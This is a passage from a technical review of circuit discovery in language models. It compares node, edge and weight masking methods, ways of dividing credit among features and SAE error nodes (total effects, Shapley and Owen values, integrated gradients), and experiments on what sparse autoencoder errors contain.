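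These nodes are nested, so some combinations of masks make no sense, such as an active neuron in an inactive layer. After training, Haider and colleagues round every mask to 0 or 1 and turn off everything inside any unit that is off. Nested variables need this kind of constraint. It also allows the finished circuit to be described at a single level, by listing the surviving neurons. The layers and heads are then names for groups of neurons rather than separate causes.

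They tested the method on three tasks with GPT-2 Small: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and giving a war an end year later than its start year. The table compares the method with Edge Pruning, which learns masks mainly for edges, and with Yu and colleagues' DiscoGP, which learns masks for edges and individual weights. "MLP neurons" are the neurons in the MLP's wide hidden layer.

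| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | MLP neurons removed | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Multi-granular | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 0.169 |
| | DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 93.1% | 6.687 |
| Pronouns | Multi-granular | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 0.337 |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.070 |
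| | DiscoGP | 13.9% | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 5.090 |
| Years | Multi-granular | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 0.048 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0.044 |
| | DiscoGP | 70.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.5% | 2.812 |

Compared with the circuits from Edge Pruning, the multi-granular circuits have far fewer nodes and about the same accuracy or better. The circuit for years has just 9 of the model's 144 heads and nothing in layers 2 to 5. The pronoun circuit uses MLPs only in layers 0, 3 and 7. However, the Edge Pruning circuits stay closer to the full model's probabilities on all three tasks.

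The comparison of sizes also favors a method that removes nodes. Haider and colleagues count a node in an edge-based circuit as removed only if it has no remaining edges, so a single edge keeps a whole MLP layer in the count. The ranking changes when they count edges instead and assume that all the nodes left in their own circuit are connected. On the name task, their circuit drops 93.7% of the edges, against 94.8% for Edge Pruning and 98.5% for DiscoGP. In a separate experiment, pruning edges afterwards raised their method's share of removed edges from 93.4% to 97.1%.

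Haider and colleagues also mask the 768 coordinates of each MLP layer's output and remove between 60% and 86% of them. Those figures deserve less weight because these coordinates line up with the axes of the residual stream, which have no special status.

The method takes little time and memory because it doesn't have to handle edges, whose possible number grows with the square of the number of nodes. It took about six minutes and 6 GB of memory on GPT-2 Small, while Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and 33 GB. It also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with one 40 GB graphics card. In a smaller Llama model, five runs with different random starts kept much the same heads. But the masks show only which nodes the task needs. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the masks don't show which nodes pass information to which, so the result is a list of nodes rather than a causal graph.

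### Masks on weights and edges

DiscoGP combines two levels of detail differently, with one set of masks on the edges between nodes and another on the individual weights inside them. The nodes are MLP layers and attention heads, with each head split into query, key, value and output parts. Yu and colleagues call the resulting subnetwork a sheaf. Their loss rewards the sheaf for giving the original model's answer, rewards the rest of the network for doing no better than chance without the sheaf, and penalizes the number of weights and edges kept.

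In a causal model of the network, weights are part of the equations rather than variables. Masking a weight therefore changes how a node responds to its inputs without adding nested nodes, so DiscoGP produces a graph of ordinary components with simplified equations.

Yu and colleagues report that a sheaf with 1.79% of the model's weights and 2.03% of its edges reached 100% accuracy on the name task. The rest of the model scored 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Results on factual questions were weaker. For questions about capitals, the sheaf's accuracy was 91.1% on the examples used to find it and 69.2% on new ones, which suggests that it partly stores particular facts.

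Sparsity in a graph's weights implies little about sparsity in its nodes. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the work, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) also tried pruning weights alone on the name task. This left only 1.87% of the weights but 93.6% of the nodes, because a node disappears only when it loses every weight. Pruning edges as well reduced the share of nodes left to 17.3%.

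Whether two tasks share a mechanism can also depend on how finely the graph divides the model. The sheaf for choosing "herself" or "himself" to match a name and the sheaf for choosing "herself" or "themselves" share 18.3% of their combined edges but only 0.9% of their combined weights. Yu and colleagues suggest that edges route the computation while weights store the knowledge each task requires. A graph of whole components would show the shared edges but not that the two tasks use almost entirely different weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses only DiscoGP's edge masks, partly because this makes the graph easier to analyze theoretically.

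The KL divergence for DiscoGP on the name task is 0.020 in the work of Yu and colleagues and 6.687 in the table above. At least part of this gap arises because the 2024 version compares probabilities only over the possible answers, whereas Haider and colleagues compare them over the whole vocabulary. A sheaf can rank "Mary" and "John" correctly and still give unusable probabilities for every other word.

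The two groups also disagree about what value removed parts should take. DiscoGP sets whatever it removes to zero. Yu and colleagues object to corrupted values because these may still carry information about the task. On the name task, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the clean and corrupted vectors passing along the edges. This is weak evidence of a leak, since changing one name should leave most of a vector unchanged, and the small difference may be all that matters. Haider and colleagues object to zeros because they put the network in an unusual state, where training may find a new way to do the task instead of the one the model normally uses. Some older circuits have low accuracy under zeroing, but this could mean either that they are incomplete or that the zeros broke them. Zeroing tests whether the parts can do the task alone, while corruption tests which parts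 respond to the difference between two inputs.

### Heads inside the edges

A feature graph can also include attention heads in its edges rather than as nodes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses features of the residual stream as nodes and records how much each head contributes to each edge.

A head node could coherently sit between two layers of residual stream features, since the earlier features affect the head and the head affects the later ones. But the node would merge everything the head carries. If features for digits and for web addresses both have arrows into head 10.2, and the head has arrows out to features that promote digits and addresses, the graph appears to show a path from digits to addresses. Dividing each feature-to-feature edge among the heads preserves which earlier feature affects which later one.

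In this method, an edge between features in adjacent layers is the sum of a part through attention, a part through the MLP layer, and a part that simply stays in the stream. The contribution of head h to the edge from s to t, its head loading, is

a_s · a_t · (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h

Here a_s and a_t are the strengths of the two features, and v_s and v_t are their directions. The matrices V_h and O_h map the head's input to its output, and attention_h is the head's attention weight from t's token to s's token. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 3, and the term in parentheses is 0.5 for each of two heads. A head with an attention weight of 0.8 contributes 2.4 to the edge, and one with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.3.

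The method needs features at every layer because information can travel between transcoder features several layers apart through many different sequences of heads. With twelve heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers allow 13⁵, or 371,293, sequences, not counting the tokens in between. Placing residual stream SAEs at each layer reduces every path between features to a single head. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing the attention layers or adding features for their outputs, but reconstruction errors built up and error nodes dominated the graphs. With residual stream SAEs, however, the parts of edges that run through MLP layers may hold only for the prompt being studied, as in other SAE graphs.

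The edges take attention as given, so Kamath and colleagues explain separately why a head attended where it did. Like Ge and colleagues, they break the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. For a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", they found two independent kinds of pair. Features for "Mary" matched features for "the token after 'Mary'", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. A single number for the head's activity could not represent both. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses the same question by splitting the space in which heads match tokens into a few interpretable parts.

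One example shows why a graph may need both features and attention heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on the word "banana" feed a later feature for a plausible property in the first case, and one for a discordant statement in the second. The heads explained this difference, because one set carried the edge when the color fitted and another set carried it when the color didn't. The banana features also differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the two answers. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

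Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. They made these changes only in the input that these heads used to decide where to attend. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This kind of experiment acts on part of an edge. The yellow feature has one value for the chosen heads and another for the rest of the network, and no intervention on a single yellow node could produce that difference.

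Placing heads inside edges therefore avoids nested nodes but makes the graph harder to read as a causal model. The loading formula takes the attention weights as given, so when the color affects the answer by changing where a head attends, the edge from "banana" doesn't include that influence. A reader has to look for it in the separate breakdown of the attention score. A high score for one token also doesn't fully explain why the head attended to it, because attention depends on the scores of all the tokens, and another token's score may have been low.

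## Dividing credit among nodes of different sizes

Each feature, error term or whole attention layer in a mixed graph is scored by how much the metric changes when that node takes its patch value, so all the scores have the same unit. When nodes overlap, depend on one another or differ in size, it can be misleading to rank the scores by importance or to add them up, for instance to say that errors account for a quarter of a behavior.

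In the two-number example, where the activation goes from (1, 0) to (4, 2) and the metric is 2x₁ + x₂, the feature accounts for 6 of the total change of 8 and the error for 2. If someone lists the whole component as a third node, it scores 8, and the three scores add up to 16. Each score is correct on its own, but the error's share of the sum falls from 25% to 12.5%. Nested nodes like these also don't form a coherent causal model, which a reader couldn't tell from a list of scores.

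### Total and direct effects

The same repetition occurs in graphs with no nested nodes. Suppose the activation passes unchanged to the next layer, where an identical SAE splits it into a feature and an error again. Patching the first feature also turns on the second, so patching either feature raises the metric by 6.

| Node | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feature, first layer | 6 | 0 |
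| Error, first layer | 2 | 0 |
| Feature, second layer | 6 | 6 |
| Error, second layer | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 |

A node's total effect includes the effects of everything that recomputes downstream. Marks and colleagues score nodes by their indirect effects, which are total effects in this sense and are called "indirect" because they concern the input's influence through the node. A node's direct effect is the change when all other nodes stay at their clean values. Holding the second layer constant blocks the first layer's influence, so the change of 8 appears only once.

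Each additional layer that passes on the activation adds 8 to the sum of total effects. With 26 layers, as in Gemma-2-2B, the sum would be 208. The sum therefore depends on both what the network does and how many of its layers have SAEs.

A node usually affects the metric partly through later nodes and partly along paths that bypass them. Suppose patching an early feature raises the metric by 3 directly and by 5 through an MLP feature that changes only because the early feature does. The early feature's total effect is 8 and the MLP feature's is 5, which add up to 13, while their direct effects are 3 and 5, which add up to 8.

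However, direct effects are a poor basis for choosing nodes. In the agreement graphs, the features that detect a plural subject influence the verb only through later nodes, so their direct effect on the metric is zero. Ranking by direct effects would remove these features, which are the start of the explanation. Marks and colleagues therefore select nodes by total effect and hold intermediate nodes constant only when computing edge weights. If everything is linear, the weights of the edges into a node add up to its total effect, and so do the weights of the edges out of it. Adding up all the edges in the graph would again count the same effects more than once.

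Total effects can also be added safely across nodes that don't affect one another. For example, the features and errors of the residual stream after one layer, taken at all tokens, don't affect one another. A claim about what share of an effect runs through errors is therefore clearest when it refers to one depth in the network.

The edges in attribution graphs are direct effects, but the influence scores that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning add up all the paths from a node to the output, so summing these scores across nodes also counts the same influence more than once. In a chain of seven features where each is the next one's only input, all seven have the same influence, and adding their scores counts it seven times.

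A replication of the SAE procedure in GPT-2 Small tried to subtract double-counted effects from the edges. Attention runs before the MLP layer in this model, so this can subtract the path through both of them twice. Suppose a feature affects the stream after the block directly, through attention, through the MLP layer, and through both in turn, and every link has strength 1. The total effect is 4. Two of the paths go through attention and two go through the MLP layer, so subtracting 2 for each leaves 0, although the direct effect is 1.

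The corrected graphs avoided double counting but still explained little, although the evidence comes from only five prompts. The top feature at the last token matched the model's most likely next word on two of them. The strongest inputs to those two features were either uninterpretable or seemed irrelevant, such as a feature for casual exclamations. The researchers blamed the SAEs, which approximate the model one layer at a time.

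### When nodes work together

So far the metric has been linear. Now let it be x₁ × x₂, which is 0 on the clean input and 8 on the patch input. Patching only the feature gives the activation (4, 0), so the metric stays at 0. Patching only the error gives (1, 2), and the metric rises to 2. The remaining 6 appears only when both nodes change, so it isn't obvious how much of it to credit to each.

| Method | Feature | Error | Sum |
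|---|---|---|---|
| Patch each node alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First-order attribution at the clean input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Start from the patch input and restore each node alone | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, both nodes moving together | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The first three methods describe what happens when one node changes, so their scores need not add up to 8. They are still useful for predicting single edits. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared first-order predictions with the actual effects of zeroing single features in four pairs of models and SAEs. Where the effect wasn't zero, the predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from linear probes, which use only the correlation between a feature's activity and the output, had the right sign in 17% to 35%.

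The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, is designed to divide up the whole change. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to divide credit among language models that work together, derives it by adding the members of a group one at a time. Each member gets the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With two nodes there are two orders:

- If the feature comes first, it adds 0 and the error then adds 8.
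- If the error comes first, it adds 2 and the feature then adds 6.

The averages are 3 for the feature and 5 for the error. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the metric gets nothing, and each member's shares add when two metrics are added.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) points out that an exact calculation has to evaluate every subset of the members. The 86 nodes of the relative clause graph for Pythia-70M have about 8 × 10²⁵ subsets.

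Computing Shapley values is feasible for a handful of nodes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it carries. Each of the three can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight combinations to evaluate. The method then combines the three shares with scores for how strongly each earlier component acts through the queries, keys and values, so the credit for the incoming edges depends on the head's total.

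Products can also inflate credit when a method multiplies each node's value by its gradient. On the patch input, the gradient of x₁ × x₂ is (2, 4). The feature gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the error gets (1, 2) · (2, 4) = 10, for a total of 16, twice the metric's value of 8. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows that this happens in gated MLP layers, which multiply two functions of their input and are used in most modern language models. Each such layer on a path doubles the path's credit, so a path through five of them would get 32 times its share. Halving the gradient at each product fixes this, and in the example gives the feature 3 and the error 5.

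### Which path the gradients follow

*EAP-GP* (2025), a paper on circuit discovery, explains that integrated gradients can be defined for any path from the clean values to the patch values, and that the path can change the result. If only the feature moves, x₂ stays at 0 and the feature's score is 0. If the feature and error move together, x₂ rises from 0 to 2 and the feature's score is 3.

The sparse feature circuit method moves them together, although *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* writes the formula as if only one node moved, which would give 0 and 2. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the method as working through the network one sublayer at a time, with a fixed number of forward passes for each. A few passes can cover thousands of features only if the features share a path. The code of Marks and colleagues also stores a location's feature strengths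 and error in a single object. So all the features and the error at one location move along a straight line at the same rate, while later parts of the network recompute.

This path has a useful property. Because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of feature directions, the activation also moves in a straight line from its clean to its patch value, whichever dictionary we use. In the example, the average gradient along this line is (1, 2.5). Each node's credit is the dot product of this average with the node's contribution to the change:

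feature: (1, 2.5) · (3, 0) = 3

error: (1, 2.5) · (0, 2) = 5

Scores at one location therefore add up to the total effect of patching that location. The match is only approximate with a finite number of sample points; the published formula with ten points gives 3.3 and 5.3. Scores at successive locations still count the same effect more than once.

The drawback is that a score no longer estimates the effect of setting that node alone to its patch value. When Marks and colleagues compared the scores with exact single-node effects, the two were still close, so the interactions within each location were probably small on their test sentences.

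Building a graph removes many nodes or edges at once, so a score that includes interactions may be the better guide. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* offers some evidence for this from GPT-2 Small. Its version of integrated gradients, which moves the input embeddings, matched the edge rankings from exact single-edge patching less closely than plain gradients did. But its graphs generally preserved the model's behavior at least as well as those built with plain gradients, and they were about as good as those from the slower method of Marks and colleagues. Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs was nearly as effective and did clearly worse only on subject-verb agreement. In the two-number example, this average gives exactly 3 and 5.

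Methods that move the input involve another choice, because an internal node may not change at a steady rate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* distinguishes two versions. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the node's change in that step. The version in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* averages the gradients first, then multiplies the average by the node's overall change. Suppose that as an input t goes from 0 to 1, a node equals t² and the metric equals the node's square. The metric rises by 1, and conductance credits the node with all of that rise, while the other version credits it with ⅔.

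Shapley values and integrated gradients agree in the table because the metric is a simple product. For the metric x₁ × x₂², which rises from 0 to 16, the Shapley values are 6 for the feature and 10 for the error, but integrated gradients give 4 and 12. Both pairs add up to 16, and no experiment on the network could show that either division is the correct one.

### Splitting a node changes the shares

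Now suppose that the metric rises by 8 only if every node takes its patch value. With one feature and one error, the Shapley value gives each 4. If a larger dictionary splits the feature in two, and both halves are necessary, the three interchangeable nodes get 8/3 each. The error's credit has fallen by a third, although the error and the network haven't changed. With 100 necessary features, the error would get 8/101, or about 0.08.

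All of these are correct Shapley values for their own lists of nodes. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) notes that the method allows inputs to be grouped at any scale, such as images instead of pixels or words instead of tokens. This is convenient, but the researcher's choice of scale can affect the result. The effect depends on interactions between nodes. With a linear metric, which has no interactions, splitting the feature divides its credit and leaves the error term's credit unchanged.

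Shapley values also avoid counting the same effect repeatedly along a path, but each node's share depends on how many nodes the path is divided into. If a first node determines a second, and patching either one raises the metric by 8, each gets 4. If the same information passes through 26 layers with a node in each, every node gets 8/26, or about 0.31. Adding SAEs to more layers would therefore make each node look less important.

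The Owen value reduces the dependence on grain by sharing credit among groups first and then within each group. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders, but it uses only those in which the members of each group are consecutive. If the two features form one group and the error forms another, four of the six orders qualify. The last node to join gets all the credit, and the error is last in two of these four orders, so it gets half the credit on average.

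| Nodes and method | First feature | Second feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, Shapley value | 4 | (none) | 4 |
| Two features, Shapley value | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |
| Two features in one group, Owen value | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Owen value restores the error's share to 4, and this share would stay the same however finely the dictionary divided the feature group. It also requires less computation. For three groups of ten nodes, about 12,300 combinations must be evaluated, compared with over a billion for the ordinary Shapley value.

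Recent work on the Owen value mostly concerns a model's inputs, or credit for pieces of text, rather than internal nodes. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such methods, recommends an ordinary index for finding the individual signals to which a model is most sensitive, and the Owen value when several signals come from the same source of evidence. It also describes the Υ-value, which shows how many signals must be present together for the output to change most. In the example above, the Υ-value would be more informative than any division of the 8, because the main fact is that all the nodes are necessary.

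Researchers still have to choose the groups. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses Owen values to divide a reward among parts of a generated text, and treats the size of these parts as a setting that trades detail against computation. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that common ways of dividing images into regions break consistency conditions between levels of the hierarchy. Their divisions gave more accurate attributions in less computing time.

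In a mixed graph, the network's architecture defines some groups, such as all the nodes at one location. Putting all the features in one group and the error term in another is harder to justify. This keeps the error term's share of the credit from changing just because the dictionary is larger or smaller, but it also treats features for grammatical number and features for relative clauses as a single unit.

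### Ranking a vector against a number

Marks and colleagues write that error nodes "cannot be fairly compared" to neurons because an error node is a long vector, and they report results with some or all of the error nodes removed. The same objection applies to comparing error nodes with features, since a feature's strength is one number.

Suppose each of the 512 coordinates of an error term in Pythia-70M contributes 0.01 in absolute value to the metric. The error node's score is then 5.12 in size if the contributions all have the same sign, and typically about 0.23 if the signs are random. Either score would pass the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for this model's relative clause graph. But if 512 features each contributed 0.01, none would pass, even though together they could matter just as much.

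A feature moves the activation along one fixed direction, whereas an error term can point in a different direction on every input. An error term's high average score may therefore come from many unrelated things that the dictionary misses.

Dividing each node's effect by its number of dimensions to correct for size would hide the error's effect if all of it came from one direction, because it would still be divided by 512. In the linear example, dividing by the length of the change instead gives 6/3 = 2 for the feature and 2/2 = 1 for the error. These numbers measure how sensitive the metric is to each node, not how much each node contributed.

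The length of a change is a poor guide to its effect in any case. Guo and colleagues describe two features that are active when Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the one that a correlation-based method ranked first hardly affected the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. (They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the contrast.)

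A fairer comparison is between the error and all the features at the same location combined. In the example, the error gets 2 and the features get 6 for the linear metric, while the error gets 5 and the features get 3 for the product. This shows how much of the effect the dictionary captures, but not whether the error matters more than any particular feature.

Large nodes can also score low even when their coordinates make large contributions, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the first-order scores of Nanda's *Attribution Patching*. If an error changes by (2, −4) and the metric is 2x₁ + x₂, the contributions are 4 and −4 and the node scores 0. This score is correct, since patching the whole error would leave the metric unchanged. But if a better dictionary turned one of these coordinates into a feature, both the feature and the remaining error would have large scores.

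Scores can also cancel across examples. A node that raises the metric by 3 on half the examples and lowers it by 3 on the rest has an average score of zero. Error terms may be especially prone to cancelling because their direction varies. Averaging the absolute values would give 3 and show that the node matters, but these averages no longer add up to the change in the metric.

### One threshold for every kind of node

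The script that Marks and colleagues released applies a single node threshold to both features and errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the same rule when it compares SAEs with neurons. A shared threshold has the advantage of treating every node as a contribution to the same metric, but it favors errors that combine many small contributions over features that make those contributions separately.

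A threshold also doesn't account for the effect of removing nodes together. In the product example, integrated gradients give the feature 3 and the error 5. A threshold of 4 keeps only the error, but the error alone raises the metric by 2. The other 3 is its share of an interaction that needs the feature. Thresholding the single-node effects, 0 for the feature and 2 for the error, also drops the feature, and the graph then can't reproduce the 6 that comes from the interaction.

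Separate thresholds for features and errors would at least make the choice visible, much as Haider and colleagues rescaled their penalty within each grain. They don't solve the problem of interactions, which requires testing nodes together. The learned mask in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* does this by choosing all the features jointly. An option that needs less compute is to apply a threshold, then add back features just below it that work well with those already in the graph.

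## Finding out what the error terms carry

The errors in a mixed graph can be large. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the Gemma Scope SAEs left 6% of the residual stream's variance unexplained after layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 53% after layer 22. A high score for an error node means the error affects the behavior. This could be because the error contains something the model computed or because the SAE distorted the activation, and the remedy depends on which.

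### Four accounts of an influential error

The simplest explanation for the error terms is that the dictionary has no direction for some of the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows with artificial data that a dictionary can miss features even when reconstruction is good. The data contained 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, while the fourth recovered 43%.

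A feature might also take several layers to build, which researchers at Anthropic call cross-layer superposition. An SAE reads one layer at a time, so it may have a direction for the finished feature and leave the earlier steps in the error term.

Or the model may store a quantity in a form that a few directions can't capture. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how SAEs cover such curves with many local features. Sometimes each stretch of the curve gets its own features, and sometimes the features overlap so much that no small group describes the curve. Part of the error is then the gap between the curve and its approximation. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an SAE can lower its training loss by using more features for a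 curve, perhaps instead of learning rarer ones, so curves could be one reason SAEs miss features.

An SAE is also poorly suited to representing something that is active on almost every token, because training penalizes active features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives evidence that such dense structure is part of the model rather than an artifact of SAE training. The researchers removed the subspace of the most frequently active features from layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained, and far fewer such features appeared.

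The last explanation is that the SAE itself causes the damage. Its encoder computes some feature strengths incorrectly, so the reconstruction is an activation the model would never produce, and later layers respond badly to it. On this explanation, the error node matters only because it corrects the distortion.

The accounts predict different results for three experiments:

| Account | Copy the error alone from another input | Ablate the errors, then restore later features | Enlarge the dictionary |
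|---|---|---|---|
| Missed features | The metric moves toward the other answer | Works as far as the missed features act through the restored ones | Part of the effect moves to new features |
| Features spread over layers | The metric moves toward the other answer | Works fully if the errors only help build the restored features | Little change, unless the dictionary covers several layers |
| Curved or dense structure | The metric moves toward the other answer | Works as far as the structure acts through the restored features | The error shrinks slowly or stops shrinking |
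| Damage by the SAE | No consistent movement | Works if later layers mainly need the restored values | Little change, but better training helps |

None of these experiments is decisive alone. Even the first column has an exception, since an encoder that makes different mistakes on singular and plural subjects would leave information about grammatical number in its error term.

### Restoring features after removing the errors

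In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors are unfinished features. They examined the Gemma-2-2B graph for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees". At the last word before the verb, a long row of residual stream errors leads to a "plural subject" feature in layer 18. The errors are more strongly connected to one another than to the features in the same layers. The researchers guessed that the errors were intermediate steps in computing the plural feature.

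They concentrated on residual stream errors because Marks and colleagues had found that removing them does far more harm than removing the errors of attention and MLP outputs. They also kept only sentences on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, because the others produced outliers in the faithfulness scores.

The researchers first replaced the residual stream errors at the last word with their averages, in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated and restored selected features in later layers to their values in the intact model. If the errors did nothing except build the plural feature, restoring that one feature should have brought faithfulness back to 1.

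Restoring one feature wasn't enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the version of the ablation. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 alone did little, although attention brings the subject's number to the last word at layer 16.

Kutsyk and colleagues point out that the test can refute their hypothesis but can't confirm it. The errors may influence the verb along two routes, one through the restored features and one that bypasses them, and restoring the features repairs only the first. The missing 0.15 to 0.25 would be consistent with a second route.

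Another difficulty is that the restored features are among those that most influence the verb, and their values come from a run in which the model got the answer right. Restoring them might bring back the correct verb no matter what had disturbed the earlier layers. A useful control would be to disturb those layers with random vectors of the same size and restore the same 25 features. If faithfulness recovered equally well, the experiment would provide little evidence about errors in particular.

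With the errors set to zero and 100 features restored, layers 16 to 19 were enough to bring faithfulness to 1.0. The researchers had expected zeros to do more harm than averages, because zero is further from an error's normal value. One possible explanation is that a zero error leaves exactly the SAE's reconstruction of the sentence, while an average error adds a vector that isn't specific to any sentence.

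### Which layers' errors matter

Ablating all the error terms at once doesn't show which ones the model depends on. The researchers therefore ablated errors in a short window of adjacent layers and slid the window through the network. Before layer 10, faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Ablating features with similar total scores lowered faithfulness even less in the early and middle layers.

With a window of eight layers, ablating the errors reduced faithfulness much more than ablating the features, even when the features had the larger total score. Layers 11 to 18 mattered most, and ablating their errors reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. When the window started at layer 0 and grew upward, faithfulness declined gradually, with a sharper drop at layer 18, and reached zero only once the window included the late layers.

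No single error node seems to be critical. This fits a computation that takes many layers, but it would also fit one missing direction that persists in the residual stream, since later errors could replace an ablated one. Kutsyk and colleagues warn about self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated part and make it look less important than it is. They also doubt that features are a fair baseline. A proper baseline would be error nodes made of known features, which nobody has.

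In the window experiments, unlike in the restoration experiment, replacing errors or features with zeros did more harm than replacing them with averages, and the difference was larger for errors. Because an average preserves whatever is the same in all the sentences, the researchers take this result as rough evidence that the errors contain information about the task as a whole, such as the fact that a relative clause has just ended, as well as about the particular subject.

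The error after layer 24 is the only error node at the last word with a negative score, so patching it makes the model worse at choosing the verb. Yet two features have positive edges into it that are among the strongest in the graph. This is possible because the error is a vector with many causes. If the two features contributed 4 and 3, for example, and everything else contributed −9, the node would score −2. The errors in the last two layers also responded differently from the earlier ones when features were restored, so the researchers suspect that they have a different role.

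### Unfinished features or missing ones

The main alternative explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features the SAEs missed. Kutsyk and colleagues find this hard to believe, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features, and verb agreement is a very common task. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, but the SAEs share a design and training objective, so they could easily all miss the same features.

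The errors might also contain redundant mechanisms left over from earlier in training. The researchers doubt this too, because ablating the errors does more harm than one would expect if the mechanisms were redundant.

A commenter on the post asked which part of the error matters. A linear function of the activation can predict some of an SAE's error, and this part seems more likely to contain real features. If only the unpredictable part mattered, the error might only be keeping the activation within its normal range. If the predictable part mattered, the errors might contain structure that is small but spread over several dimensions. Learning it would use up several of the SAE's features and barely improve the reconstruction.

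Kutsyk answered that copying an error from the other sentence pushes the model toward the other verb, which suggests that the error carries specific information. The commenter agreed that this weakens the mundane explanation but thought both explanations could be partly true. Neither of them had tested this directly by repeating the ablations with each part of the error separately.

The project also tried to test the cross-layer idea with crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for several layers. If the errors are unfinished versions of later features, a crosscoder should find them. Training went badly and many features never became active, so this test still has to be done.

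Hua looked instead for combinations of properties, such as "exactly one of these two statements is true". The test sentences were of the form "Bob: The city of Baku is in Azerbaijan", and the properties included who was speaking and whether the sentence was true. Simple classifiers detected the combinations better in the error than in the reconstruction. In later tests on other data, classifiers also seemed to do better on the error than on the full residual stream, but a better training method reversed that result, and Hua now distrusts the earlier comparisons.

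### Do errors do more harm than noise?

The suspicion that SAE reconstruction errors are unusually damaging goes back to *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024). Gurnee replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

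The ratio stayed above 2 for the current token when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so the gap didn't arise only because errors at different tokens reinforced one another. Reconstructions that were too short didn't explain the gap either. The gap varied a great deal, as some reconstructions did about as much harm as random vectors and others did far more.

Geometry partly explains this. In a stream with 768 dimensions, a random vector has about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its length along any given direction, so it will barely affect later layers that read a few particular directions and suppress weak signals. An SAE's error is more likely to lie along directions the model uses. One commenter suggested that this could be a good sign, since a dictionary with the right directions and slightly wrong strengths would produce this kind of error.

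Real activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so evenly spread noise may be the wrong comparison. Lee and Heimersheim tried more realistic noise in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They moved each activation toward another real one, or toward a random vector with the same covariance as real ones. At layer 6, these changes did about as much harm as the SAE. Results varied by layer, but the harm was generally closer to the SAE's than the old baseline's was. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark write that the effect disappears with a better baseline, a stronger claim than these results support.

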